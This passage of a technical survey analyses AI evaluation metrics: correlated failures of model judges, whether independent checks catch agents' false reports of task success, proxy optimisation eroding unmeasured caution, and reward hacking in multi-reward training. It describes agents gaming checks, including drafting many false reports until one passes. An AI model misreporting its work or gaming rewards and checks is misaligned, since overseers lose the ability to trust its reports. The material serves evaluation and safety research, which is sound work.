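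A simple model can explain this. Suppose that a fraction π of problems defeat every model, and that each model errs independently with probability α on the rest. The chance that all m models fail is

$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

The second term approaches zero as m grows, but π remains. Chen argues that a shared fault of this kind, rather than tail dependence in general, explains the excess. In simulations, the normal prediction was too low by a factor of at most about four under a smooth form of tail dependence, but by a factor of more than ten million when 5% of cases had a shared fault.

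The evidence for the shared fault is weaker than the evidence that the models often fail together. It comes from 17 problems, and the size of the excess depends on how the correlation is calculated. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used an unsuitable correlation and estimated the factor at 32. An error in the benchmark's answer key could also make it look as if every model had failed a problem.

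The format of the questions strongly affected how often all the models failed together. On 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, the 52 models never all got the same question wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions and asked for free answers, all the models failed on 10 of them. With four options to choose from, some model will usually be right by luck. But Kohli's nine judges all chose a wrong label on 51 of 1,000 pairs, even with only three labels available.

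Chen's models solved problems rather than grading answers. The result applies to metrics only if models that can't solve a problem also tend to misjudge answers to it. That is plausible for judge models, but less so for a program that checks answers by running code.

### Whether independent checks make gaming rare

In November 2026, Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, put forward a more optimistic theorem. An AI agent reports whether it has completed a task, and K checks look for false reports. If check k catches a false report with probability $s_k$, and the checks are independent, a false report escapes them all with probability

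$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-s_k)$$

If $K$ independent checks each catch half of all false reports, the probability that a false report passes all of them is $0.5^K$. Su concludes that gaming falls geometrically with the number of independent checks, and suggests using such checks in place of a perfect metric, which is harder to obtain.

The product is correct if the checks are independent, but even a small shared blind spot makes it wrong. Suppose 5% of false reports are of a kind that no check can catch, each check still catches half of all false reports, and the checks are independent on the other 95%.

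| Checks | False reports that escape, fully independent checks | False reports that escape, 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

The correlation between any two of these checks is only about 0.05. Ten checks have an effective number of nearly seven, but about 50 times as many false reports escape them as the geometric rule predicts. A developer who tested the checks in pairs would probably conclude they were independent.

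The measured panels look more like the last column. If the nine judges in Kohli's test had made errors independently, at their individual error rates, they would all have been wrong on about 0.04 of every 1,000 sentence pairs. They were all wrong on 51, about as many as two or three independent judges would produce. If Chen's 67 models had made errors independently, it would have been practically impossible for all of them to fail together.

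Su's theorem assumes fixed catch rates as well as independence, but *Odds Law* (2026) argues that a checker's ability to tell right from wrong can collapse once a system optimises its outputs for acceptance. Repeated attempts may be enough to get a false report past the checks. If one false report in 1,000 escapes every check, an agent that can draft 1,000 different false reports and test them against the checks has a 63% chance of finding one that gets through.

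The theorem is also meant to limit the gaming rate, which Su defines as the share of claimed successes that are false, but the product gives the chance that a particular false report escapes detection. Suppose an agent makes 990 false reports and 10 true ones, and one false report in ten escapes detection. About 99 false reports and 10 true ones are then accepted, so around 91% of accepted reports are false.

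Su's experiments hardly test the theorem. In a simulation, replacing the multi-metric review with a single success metric raised the gaming rate only from 0.115 to 0.117. In 240 runs with two real models, the gaming rate was between zero and 1.7%, which left almost no gaming for additional checks to prevent. Su acknowledges that the independence assumption does not hold if the agent can influence which check it faces, and asks developers to report where it fails.

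The first few checks can still be worthwhile, especially if they work in different ways. A language-model judge and a program that runs the agent's code are less likely to miss the same errors than two language-model judges are. *Odds Law* similarly distinguishes proof checkers, whose rules limit false acceptances however the proof was produced, from learned reward models, which often have no such limit.

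To find out how many failures escape every check, a developer has to measure this directly, for example by planting known failures and counting how many pass all the checks. If none of 300 independent planted failures gets through, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is about 1%, by the same 3/n rule as for a clean test. Under the geometric rule, ten checks that each catch half of failures would let about 0.1% through, and confirming that would take about 3,000 planted failures. The bound applies only to failures like the planted ones, so it may be too low for a system that has learned to avoid the checks.

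## Deciding which metrics to include

Averages, minimums and pass marks only combine the scores a developer already has. Adding a second judge of factuality may raise the effective number of metrics, but it gives no information about kinds of harm that no metric measures. A developer can choose what to measure by listing everything it values and measuring each item, or by looking for metrics that have tracked the goal in the past, but both approaches have trouble with rare failures.

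### What happens to attributes that no metric covers

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world and a robot that acts on the person's behalf. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with only J of the attributes (J < L) and ignores the rest. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits how high the attributes can be together.

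If the optimisation settles at some state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose that one of them is not:

1. The attribute is above its minimum, so the robot can lower it a little.
2. C rises strictly with every attribute, so lowering this one frees some of the resource.
3. C is continuous, so the robot can spend what it has freed on a small rise in a listed attribute.
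4. The proxy rises with the listed attribute and ignores the unlisted one, so the robot's score goes up.

The robot could therefore still improve its score, so the optimisation had not finished.

In the running example, suppose the developer values helpfulness, refusals of known dangerous requests, factuality, and caution, meaning the refusal of dangerous requests unlike any in the tests. Only the first three have metrics. An attribute at level x uses x² units of a budget of 100, no level can go below zero, and the goal is the sum of the four levels. The developer starts with a very cautious model and optimises the sum of the three metrics. If the three listed attributes stay equal and the model always uses its whole budget, the results are:

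| Caution | Each listed attribute | Proxy (sum of three) | Goal (sum of four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| 0 | 5.8 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The goal improves at first, because the model began with more caution than the developer needed. Once caution falls below 5, the goal gets worse, and gaining the last third of a point on the proxy lowers caution by two points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same budget and goal in an example about content recommendation, where the designers list two of four attributes. Utility also rises and then falls in that example, whichever two they list.

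The loss in the table is modest because caution can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the goal eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to impossible or undesirable states. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set.) Second, the minimum of some unlisted attribute must be low enough.

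For example, suppose each extra point on an attribute doubles the resource it uses. All four attributes start at zero and use one unit each of a budget of four. Lowering caution can free at most one unit, which is worth about 1.25 points on the proxy. The robot would still lower caution from −10 to −20 to gain a thousandth of a point.

### Remedies within the model

One remedy is to make the robot hold every unlisted attribute constant. Then any gain on the proxy is a gain in utility, provided the listed attributes count toward the proxy as they do toward the person's utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is difficult, because the set of things the robot must leave alone is large and unknown. A KL penalty is a rough substitute, but it barely changes when rare failures become more or less frequent.

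Another remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This isn't guaranteed to help if the robot may destroy a large amount of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain, and in that case the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers unlisted attributes only as far as it must to free resources for gains elsewhere. The person should then list the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. This is certain to raise utility if each step is small enough.

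In the table, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x), so the attribute with the lowest level is the most sensitive. When caution is at 8, the developer is right to list the other three attributes. At 5, all four sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. At 2, caution should be on the list. Combining the remedies works best in theory. If the person always lists the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

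To revise the proxy, the person needs to see how far the unlisted attributes have fallen, and the theoretical model assumes they see everything. A developer whose AI system has gone from one harmful answer in a million to one in 100,000 would probably not notice from ordinary tests, so it wouldn't know to change the list.

A different remedy comes from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who studied employees with several tasks. It can be better to reward the measurable task less strongly, as when a school pays teachers a fixed salary instead of linking pay to test scores. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this lesson to AI systems in general. For the model in the table, that would mean stopping while caution was still around 5.

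### When an unlisted attribute rises with a listed one

The second premise is the most doubtful. It implies that the robot can always gain by lowering an unlisted attribute alone, which may be false if the same skill produces both that attribute and a listed one. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, economists call two tasks substitutes if working on one makes working on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier.

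Suppose that refusals and caution depend on the same judgement, so the two are always at the same level, though each still uses its share of the budget. Optimising the three metrics now leaves helpfulness and factuality at 6.3 and the other two at 3.2, and the goal rises from 17.3 to 19.0. Caution is still lower than the developer would like, because the metrics count the judgement's effect on refusals but not on caution. If caution used no extra budget once the model had learned to refuse, it would rise with refusals to 5.8.

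A developer can therefore protect some attributes without measuring them, by choosing metrics that are hard to raise without those attributes. This works only if the metric and the attribute stay linked when the developer optimises for the metric. Training directly on the test requests could raise refusals without improving judgement, as in the earlier example of causal Goodhart.

Unlisted attributes may also do better if the system's behaviour partly reflects the real goal. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give each attribute an effective weight:

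$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if a metric covers attribute } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if none does} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is the attribute's true weight, $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is how much the evaluation drives behaviour. They prove that a system with a fixed budget puts less effort into uncovered attributes than the developer would want. In the example, with λ at one half and all the other weights at 1, caution settles at 2.8 and the goal at 19.4. The outcome is milder than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which corresponds to λ = 1. The proof assumes that effort on one attribute does not affect the others, so it excludes complements.

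Wang and Huang also argue that metrics cover a smaller share of an agent's attributes as it gains tools, because pairs of tools can interact badly. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one attribute, 10 tools give 55 attributes and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer with three metrics per tool, each covering one attribute, would cover 55% of the attributes with 10 tools and 6% with 100.

The paper's conclusion that distortion grows without limit doesn't follow. In its model, a system with no metrics would follow the developer's true weights exactly, so lower coverage doesn't always mean more distortion. The count also treats every interaction as equally important, and a single end-to-end test might cover many of them.

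Experiments suggest that leaving something out is often, but not always, harmful. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings, and five of them led to low true reward. Four of the nine measured the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of those led to low true reward. The other five measured the wrong thing or too little of it, and four of them led to low true reward, including a proxy for pandemic policy that ignored political cost. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

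### Why a complete list can still fail

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objects to this limit in *Against Proxy Optimization*. A proxy may respond to everything people value and still be simpler than their actual values. Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that rise with every attribute but may trade attributes off at the wrong rates.

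The theorem applies when the possible attribute levels lie within a bounded region. Unlimited optimisation of some continuous proxy that rises with every attribute will drive the goal to η or below if and only if some point on the region's Pareto front has a goal value of η or less. The proof shows that any point on the front, including the one people like least, can be the unique maximum of such a proxy.

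In the four-attribute example, the worst points on the front have one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, for a goal value of 10. Even a simple weighted sum can do a lot of harm:

| Weights (helpfulness, refusals, factuality, caution) | Goal after full optimisation |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20.0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 17.3 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 17.3 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 12.8 |

Giving helpfulness three times its proper weight is as bad as leaving out caution altogether, so a developer who covers everything on the list still has to get the weights roughly right.

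Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some proxies that rise with both, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The theorem shows that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Under the theorem, the goal can fall to its lowest possible value only in regions of an unusual shape, where some point on the front is no better than any other possible point. This can't happen in the four-attribute example, because even the worst point on the front is better than having every attribute at zero.

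### Building a metric from past experiments

Technology companies often choose metrics by their track record. A company tests a change by showing it to a random group of users for a week or two, then decides whether to launch it. Its main long-term measure, the north star metric, usually moves too little in that time to give a clear answer. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments on a large recommendation system to construct a substitute from metrics that react faster.

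They judge a metric by two properties:

- Sensitivity is the share of past experiments in which the metric showed a statistically significant change.
- Directionality is how well the metric's short-term changes match the long-term changes in the north star, which they measure by the correlation across experiments.

Metrics that better predict the long-term north star tend to be less sensitive. Among 70 metrics in over 300 experiments, the short-term value of the north star had the highest correlation with its own long-term value but the lowest sensitivity.

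The substitute is a weighted average of several metrics. Zito and colleagues search for weightings on the Pareto front of sensitivity and correlation. One simple method is to draw weights at random and discard any weighting that another dominates. A more directed search is to divide sensitivity into 14 ranges and look for the highest correlation within each. The two methods gave similar fronts for five metrics, but the directed search did better with 15. People then use their knowledge of the product to pick one weighting from the front.

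The researchers fitted the weights on about 300 experiments, with daily active users as the north star, and tested the resulting metric on more than 500 later ones. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star, and they say the usual gain is 6 to 10 times. It detected 72% of the experiments with a significant long-term effect, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. It never moved significantly in the opposite direction to a significant long-term effect, though in other analyses this happened in fewer than 1% of experiments.

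Much of the new metric's extra sensitivity is hard to check. Based on the published figures, when the new metric moved significantly, at least four in five experiments had no significant long-term effect to compare it with. In such experiments, the north star metric moved in the same direction on average, but this is weaker evidence than a significant long-term effect would be.

Zito and colleagues designed the method for product experiments, and in their setting every experiment yields a long-term result within a month. An AI developer worried about one harmful answer in a million may have usable records for only a couple of dozen earlier models. The method could also steer this developer away from the metrics they need most. A count of severe failures would be zero in nearly every test, so it would rarely show a significant change and would score close to zero on sensitivity.

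### Why a good record says little about rare failures

A metric's record of agreement in past experiments mostly reflects ordinary cases. If one change in 1,000 introduces a serious failure, 300 past experiments have a 74% chance of containing no example of it. A metric that would have caught the failure could then have the same record as one that would have missed it.

Cross and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. For any tolerance and any share of exceptions, however small, there is a proxy that matches people's values within that tolerance in all other cases but still gives its highest score to the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. Its values are exactly right for three settings, but it ranks the fourth, which makes two trains crash, above the others. They admit that their general construction is not natural, so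 the result is a reason to be cautious about high agreement but doesn't show that real proxies will fail this way.

Trying many metrics creates a separate problem because some will correlate with past harm by chance. Suppose a developer has records for 20 earlier models and tries 50 metrics that are unrelated to harm or to each other. Each metric's sample correlation with harm has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.23. The highest of the 50 correlations is expected to be about 0.5, which would pass a conventional significance test if that metric were the only one tried.

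If one of the 50 metrics had a true correlation of 0.4 with harm, it would show the highest correlation in a sample of 20 past cases only about a third of the time. With 300 cases, the highest correlation among 50 unrelated metrics would average only about 0.13, so a true correlation of 0.4 would stand out.

Fitting weights increases the effect of chance. If 15 metrics are unrelated to the goal, an unrestricted weighted sum of them fitted to 20 cases would still typically have a correlation of almost 0.9 with the goal on those cases. With 300 cases, the correlation would be about 0.22. Zito and colleagues' check on later experiments guards against this kind of error, but a developer with only 20 cases can set few aside for such a check. Checking new cases also won't help with failures that appear in neither the old cases nor the new ones.

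### Metrics that mislead in particular groups

A metric may have a good record overall but be misleading for some users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes checking for this with the fragility rate, which is how often a metric's change within a group of users has the opposite sign to the long-term change across all users.

| | Advertising | Video recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated experiments | 50 | 30 |
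| Metric agrees with the overall long-term direction | 100% | 97% |
| Fragility rate | 13% | 68% |

Both columns describe the same kind of metric, a measure of early use. It performs about the same overall in both settings, but in video recommendation it indicates the wrong direction in most groups. Amudala suggests that very active users may have little room to watch more, so a change that attracts occasional users can lower the figures for active ones.

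The overall agreement is less impressive than it looks. All 50 advertising experiments are random subsets of a single trial. The long-term effect was positive in all of them and in 29 of the 30 video experiments, so a rule that approved every change would have had the same record, 100% for advertising and 97% for video.

The fragility rate has a weakness too, because it compares a group's short-term result with everyone's long-term result. If a change harms very active users, a metric that falls for them is correct, but the rate counts it as misleading. Amudala also does not correct for testing many groups. Pure noise would produce a rate of around 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 68%, but it could explain some of the flips in the advertising data.

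Amudala's guidelines allow a fragility rate of up to 70% if the overall direction is usually right. This may be reasonable for deciding whether to launch a new video feed, but it would be a poor rule for rare harms, which could be concentrated in one group. If higher refusal scores went with less harm in English but more harm in a language that makes up 1% of traffic, the overall correlation would barely reflect the harm in that language, even though people would send 100,000 queries a day in it. A developer can compare the metric with observed harm separately for each language or type of request, but each comparison would then include fewer failures.

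### What it would take to validate a metric on rare failures

A developer needs actual failures to validate a metric on rare failures. The figures below assume that one answer in a million is harmful and that the developer can reliably recognise each harmful answer. The last two rows also assume that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between the metric and the failure rates of different models.

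| What the developer wants to know | What it needs | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| What share of harmful answers the metric flags, to within 10 points | 100 harmful answers | 100 million |
| Whether one model fails twice as often as another | About 23 harmful answers from one and 46 from the other | 23 million from each |
| Whether a metric chosen in advance predicts failure rates | About 30 models, 25 harmful answers from each | 750 million |
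| The same for 50 candidate metrics, allowing for luck | About 60 models, 25 harmful answers from each | 1.5 billion |

The last two rows are optimistic. With 25 harmful answers, a model's failure rate is known only to within about 40%, and this noise weakens any correlation with the metric.

The chat model in the running example gives 100 million answers in ten days, so the harder part is recognising the harmful ones. Reviewing only the answers that the metric flags doesn't reveal the harmful ones it misses. If it misses half of all harmful answers, about one in two million unflagged answers is harmful, and reviewers would have to read around six million of them for a 95% chance of finding even one. False alarms also add work, because a metric that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers produces about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful answer, flagged or not.

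Importance sampling would cut the 750 million answers to between 38 and 75 million if it were as efficient as it was for Angell and colleagues, but the estimates could still leave out some kinds of failure.

Planting known failures takes far less effort. With 100 planted harmful answers, the developer can estimate the share that a metric flags to within 10 percentage points, though only for failures like the planted ones. A sensible first step is to use planted failures to reject metrics that miss obvious harm, and to drop any metric with no plausible connection to the feared failure before looking at its track record. Cutting the candidates from 50 to five this way would reduce the number of past models needed from about 60 to about 42.

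## Choosing among systems on a Pareto front

A developer that doesn't know how much weight to give each metric can still discard the dominated versions, because for each of them some other version does at least as well on every metric. The developer then needs another rule to choose among the versions on the front, and its choice depends largely on that rule.

### From a front to a single choice

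In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with separate rewards for correct answers, the required format and keeping answers short enough. They compared fixed equal weights with DRBO, an existing method that adjusts the weights during training, and with their own method, AMRP, which gives more weight to rewards that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over three sets of problems.

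| Version | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, using recent changes in reward | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| DRBO, using reward levels | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP dominates the untrained model, and both DRBO versions dominate the one with fixed weights. That leaves a front of three.

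If the developer weights all the metrics equally, the first DRBO version ranks first, although it solves fewer problems than the model did before training. AMRP ranks first only if accuracy counts more than 5.4 times as much as each of the other metrics.

If the developer instead sets a minimum, requiring the model to be at least as accurate as it was before training, only AMRP qualifies. Developers can also set minimums for all metrics but one and maximise that one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a similar approach to training, with one primary objective and constraints on the others.

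The developer can also look at the three profiles and use its judgement, as Zito and colleagues did when they chose among weightings. This lets the developer draw on knowledge that isn't in the scores, but it makes the choice harder for others to check.

### Versions that no weights can select

A weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose version X scores 90 on helpfulness and 60 on factuality, Y scores 60 and 90, and Z scores 74 on both. Neither X nor Y dominates Z. If helpfulness has weight w and factuality has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum is 60 + 30w for X, 90 − 30w for Y, and 74 for Z. The higher of X's and Y's sums is always at least 75, so Z never ranks first, whatever the weights.

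On a plot of the two metrics, Z lies just inside the straight line from X to Y. A weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points. If the whole front curves inwards, it can only select the endpoints, as *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out for the alignment of language models. These are specialists, and a specialist's one high score may be mostly error.

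The scale of the scores affects which versions the weights can select. If the developer took logarithms of the scores first, equal weights would rank versions by the product of their scores and select Z, because 74 × 74 is 5,476 and 90 × 60 is 5,400. Taking logarithms doesn't change which versions dominate others.

Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, proved how large this gap must be for many randomly placed candidates. They assume that the scores fill a box, with a density that is bounded and nowhere zero. With d metrics, the expected share of the front that no weights can select is, for large numbers of candidates, between

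$$\frac{d-1}{4d-2} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \frac{d!}{d^d}$$

The share of the front that no choice of weights can reach is 17% to 50% for two metrics and 22% to 96% for five. In simulations, it was about 31% with two metrics and rose as metrics were added. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011), an earlier paper on the same method, similarly found that weights could reach about 70% of the front.

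The weighted Tchebycheff rule avoids the problem. It selects the version with the smallest value of

$$\max_j \lambda_j\,(z_j^* - M_j)$$

where $z_j^*$ is the best score on metric j and $\lambda_j$ is the metric's weight. With equal weights of 1, the largest shortfall is 30 for X and Y but only 16 for Z, so Z wins. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), this rule can reach every part of the front as the weights vary. It is harder to use in training, because the maximum isn't smooth and optimisation converges slowly.

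Another option is to reward a candidate for how much it increases the front's hypervolume, which is the area or volume of all the scores the front dominates. Adding Z to the front of X and Y increases this area by 196 units, so Z earns a reward. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of reward to train models that design circuits, with power, performance and area as the metrics. The resulting front had a relative hypervolume 14.4 percentage points higher than the front from training on a single combined score. With the combined score, the models tended to repeat earlier circuits. These results cover the quality and variety of the designs, but not how often a design fails in rare conditions.

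The choice of rule matters less when the metrics hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) searched for better harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act as an agent. On one benchmark, the front contained two harnesses in early rounds, but by the last round one harness was best on both metrics.

### Rankings that depend on weights and rivals

Combined rankings can be very sensitive to the weights. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examined seven benchmarks that rank models by their average score over several tasks. They calculated that randomizing some of a task's answer labels, while leaving a share α intact, would keep the models in the same order on that task but shrink the gaps between their scores to α times their former size. This changes the average ranking in the same way as lowering the task's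 weight.

Zhang and Hardt then searched for the mixture of noise that changed the overall ranking most, usually keeping at least 1% of each task's labels. On OpenLLM, a benchmark with very varied tasks, 54% of pairs of models changed order, compared with 11% on GLUE, where the tasks are more alike. Across benchmarks, the correlation between task diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96. These are worst cases, but OpenLLM remained unstable under milder changes. With at least half of the labels intact on every task, 13% of pairs still changed order, and one model moved by 45% of the length of the ranking.

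Another eleven benchmarks rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a random rival on a random task. Here the ranking can also depend on which other models take part. In an example by Zhang and Hardt with nine tasks, models 1 and 2 each win 10 of 18 comparisons. After a fourth model joins, model 1 has won 16 of 27 and model 2 has won 19, although the original three models still have the same order on every task. (The paper's figure for model 1 corresponds to 17 wins, but its rankings give 16.)

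This is an instance of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting that Zhang and Hardt apply to tasks and models. With three or more tasks and models, no method of combining task rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete ranking whatever the task rankings are.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
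- The order of two models depends only on their order on the tasks.

Pareto dominance avoids the conflict because it doesn't give a complete ranking. In the example, model 2 beats the new model on all nine tasks, so a developer who discarded dominated models before counting wins would still have a tie between models 1 and 2. But a new model that no other model dominates could change the result.

Zhang and Hardt measured the stability of rankings based on ordinary task scores. They did not measure rare failures.

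### How many versions the front keeps

Suppose that n versions have independent scores on d metrics, without ties. Let A(n, d) be the expected size of the front. With one metric there is a single winner, so A(n, 1) = 1. For more metrics:

1. Rank the versions from best to worst on the last metric.
2. Only the versions ranked above the kth can dominate it, because the rest are worse on the last metric.
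3. The kth version is therefore on the front if, among the first k versions, nothing dominates it on the other d − 1 metrics.
4. Those k versions have A(k, d − 1) front members on average. Each version is equally likely to be one of them, so the kth version's chance is A(k, d − 1)/k.

Adding up these chances gives

$$A(n,d) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{A(k,d-1)}{k}$$

The same chances give the average rank of a front member on any one metric. For 1,000 versions:

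| Independent metrics | Expected front size | Average rank on one metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1st |
| 2 | 7.5 | 134th |
| 3 | 29 | 225th |
| 4 | 76 | 293rd |
| 5 | 157 | 344th |
| 10 | 765 | 470th |

An average version ranks about 500th. With ten metrics, three quarters of the versions are on the front, and they are hardly better than the rest on any particular metric. Even a metric that is pure noise enlarges the front. Adding one to a set of two metrics increases the front's expected size from 7.5 versions to 29.

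Correlation between metrics can change these numbers a lot. The front has one member if two metrics rank all versions in the same order, and 1,000 if they rank them in opposite orders. Five metrics made up of two independent metrics and exact copies of them give the same front as the two alone.

A trade-off between metrics produces large fronts. Suppose the sum of two scores can't exceed a fixed limit and $n$ versions are spread evenly over the triangle below it. The correlation between the scores is only −0.5, but the expected front has about $\sqrt{\pi n} - 1$ members, which is about 55 when $n = 1{,}000$. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) studies the same kind of limit with $d$ metrics and points that arrive one by one. It finds that the number of points not dominated by any earlier point grows like $n^{1-1/d}$.

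However, correlation alone doesn't determine the size of the front. Hsiao and colleagues show that for large n the front grows like $(\ln n)^{d-1}/(d-1)!$ even when the metrics depend on each other, as long as their conditions on the density hold. Under those conditions, some versions must come close to the best possible score on all metrics at once, which a strict trade-off rules out. The formula is inaccurate for ordinary values of n. For 1,000 versions and five independent metrics, it gives a front of 95 versions instead of 157.

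If the front is large, the developer has so far selected only weakly. Choosing at random from a front of 157 versions would put little pressure on any metric. But the version with the highest average score is always on the front, because no other version can dominate it. If the developer picks that version, the selection pressure is the same as if it had picked the best of all 1,000 without finding the front first.

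A wide front is more useful during a search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a method that improves prompts by having a language model study what went wrong and rewrite them. GEPA uses one metric but treats each validation problem as a separate objective. In each round it:

1. finds the prompts with the best score so far on at least one problem;
2. removes any that another of these prompts dominates;
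3. picks one at random, with a higher chance for prompts that lead on more problems;
4. rewrites it, and adds the new prompt to the pool if it does better on a small batch of problems.

The researchers compared Pareto-based selection with two other selection rules on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B. The average score was 48.8 with the original prompts. It rose to 54.9 when they always rewrote the best prompt, to 54.0 when they kept the best four, and to 61.3 with Pareto-based selection. Always rewriting the best prompt could leave the search stuck after a single improvement.

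GEPA's front contains only prompts that score highest on at least one problem, so a prompt that came second on every problem would never be chosen for rewriting. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes this rule as a way to keep task specialists available. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that the rule affects only which prompts GEPA rewrites, and that GEPA finally returns the prompt with the highest average score.

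The comparison used average scores, which a rare failure would barely change. In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for failures by rewarding it for lowering a model's score. It found an instruction, padded with irrelevant trivia, that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics test from 76% to 10%. This shows that the search can find unusual failures, but the experiment didn't measure how often users would encounter them.

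### How a gamed version stays on the front

Barring ties, a version with the highest score on even one metric is on the Pareto front, however badly it does on the others. To dominate it, another version would have to score at least as high on that metric, and none does. A version can therefore reach the front by gaming a single metric.

Whether the developer then chooses this version depends on the rule for the final choice. If the rule is to pick the version with the highest average, one very large error can be enough to decide the choice, as in the earlier power-law examples. A minimum standard on the other metrics would reject the version only if it did badly on them.

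Training can lead to the same outcome. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a model that can follow either of two strategies and earns one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer:

| Strategy | Correct | Short | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for short answers | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Aim for correct answers | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

Both strategies are on the front. Li and colleagues prove that training ends up with the first, whatever the model did at the start. Their proof uses an idealised form of GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. It covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and scores earning one above earning neither. They conclude that Pareto optimality on the rewards is not sufficient.

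Their experiments show similar behaviour in real models. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 22% of problems within four attempts when they added a reward for brevity to one for correctness, and 58% when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers. Requiring correctness first acts as a minimum standard for each answer. In a run with fixed equal weights, Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 26% to 9% over five training steps while the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97. A wrong answer with the right format and length earned two points out of three.

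A model trained to reach a Pareto front can still be unhelpful or fail in rare cases. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents an efficient algorithm for training on several objectives and reports better results than earlier methods on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. It proves that the algorithm converges to a point where no objective can improve without another getting worse. A model that always gave the shortest possible answer could satisfy that condition. The guarantee also covers only the objectives used in training, so it does not protect against a rare failure that none of them measures.

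*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) presents a method for training image generators that tries to remove gamed metrics before looking for a Pareto front. During training, a separate model inspects the images and drops any reward model that seems to have been exploited. Li and colleagues report that the method also collapsed when they applied it to language models.

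These collapses affect a large share of answers, so an ordinary accuracy test can detect them. They provide little evidence about failures as rare as one in a million.

A developer could try to avoid gamed versions by excluding the top scorer on each metric and choosing from the middle of the front. This works if a few versions each have one large, separate error. With the same power-law errors, removing one version per metric may not be enough, because the largest error among 1,000 would be about 30 and the second-largest a little over 20.

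Errors that the metrics share are a bigger problem, because they can make a version look balanced. Suppose a version should score 65 on both helpfulness and factuality, but its confident style raises both scores by 10. It then scores 75 on each, dominates version Z from the earlier example and looks like the best compromise between X and Y. With a larger shared error, it could dominate every other version and be the only one on the front. A version that is alone on the front may therefore be the best one, or its scores may all be too high.

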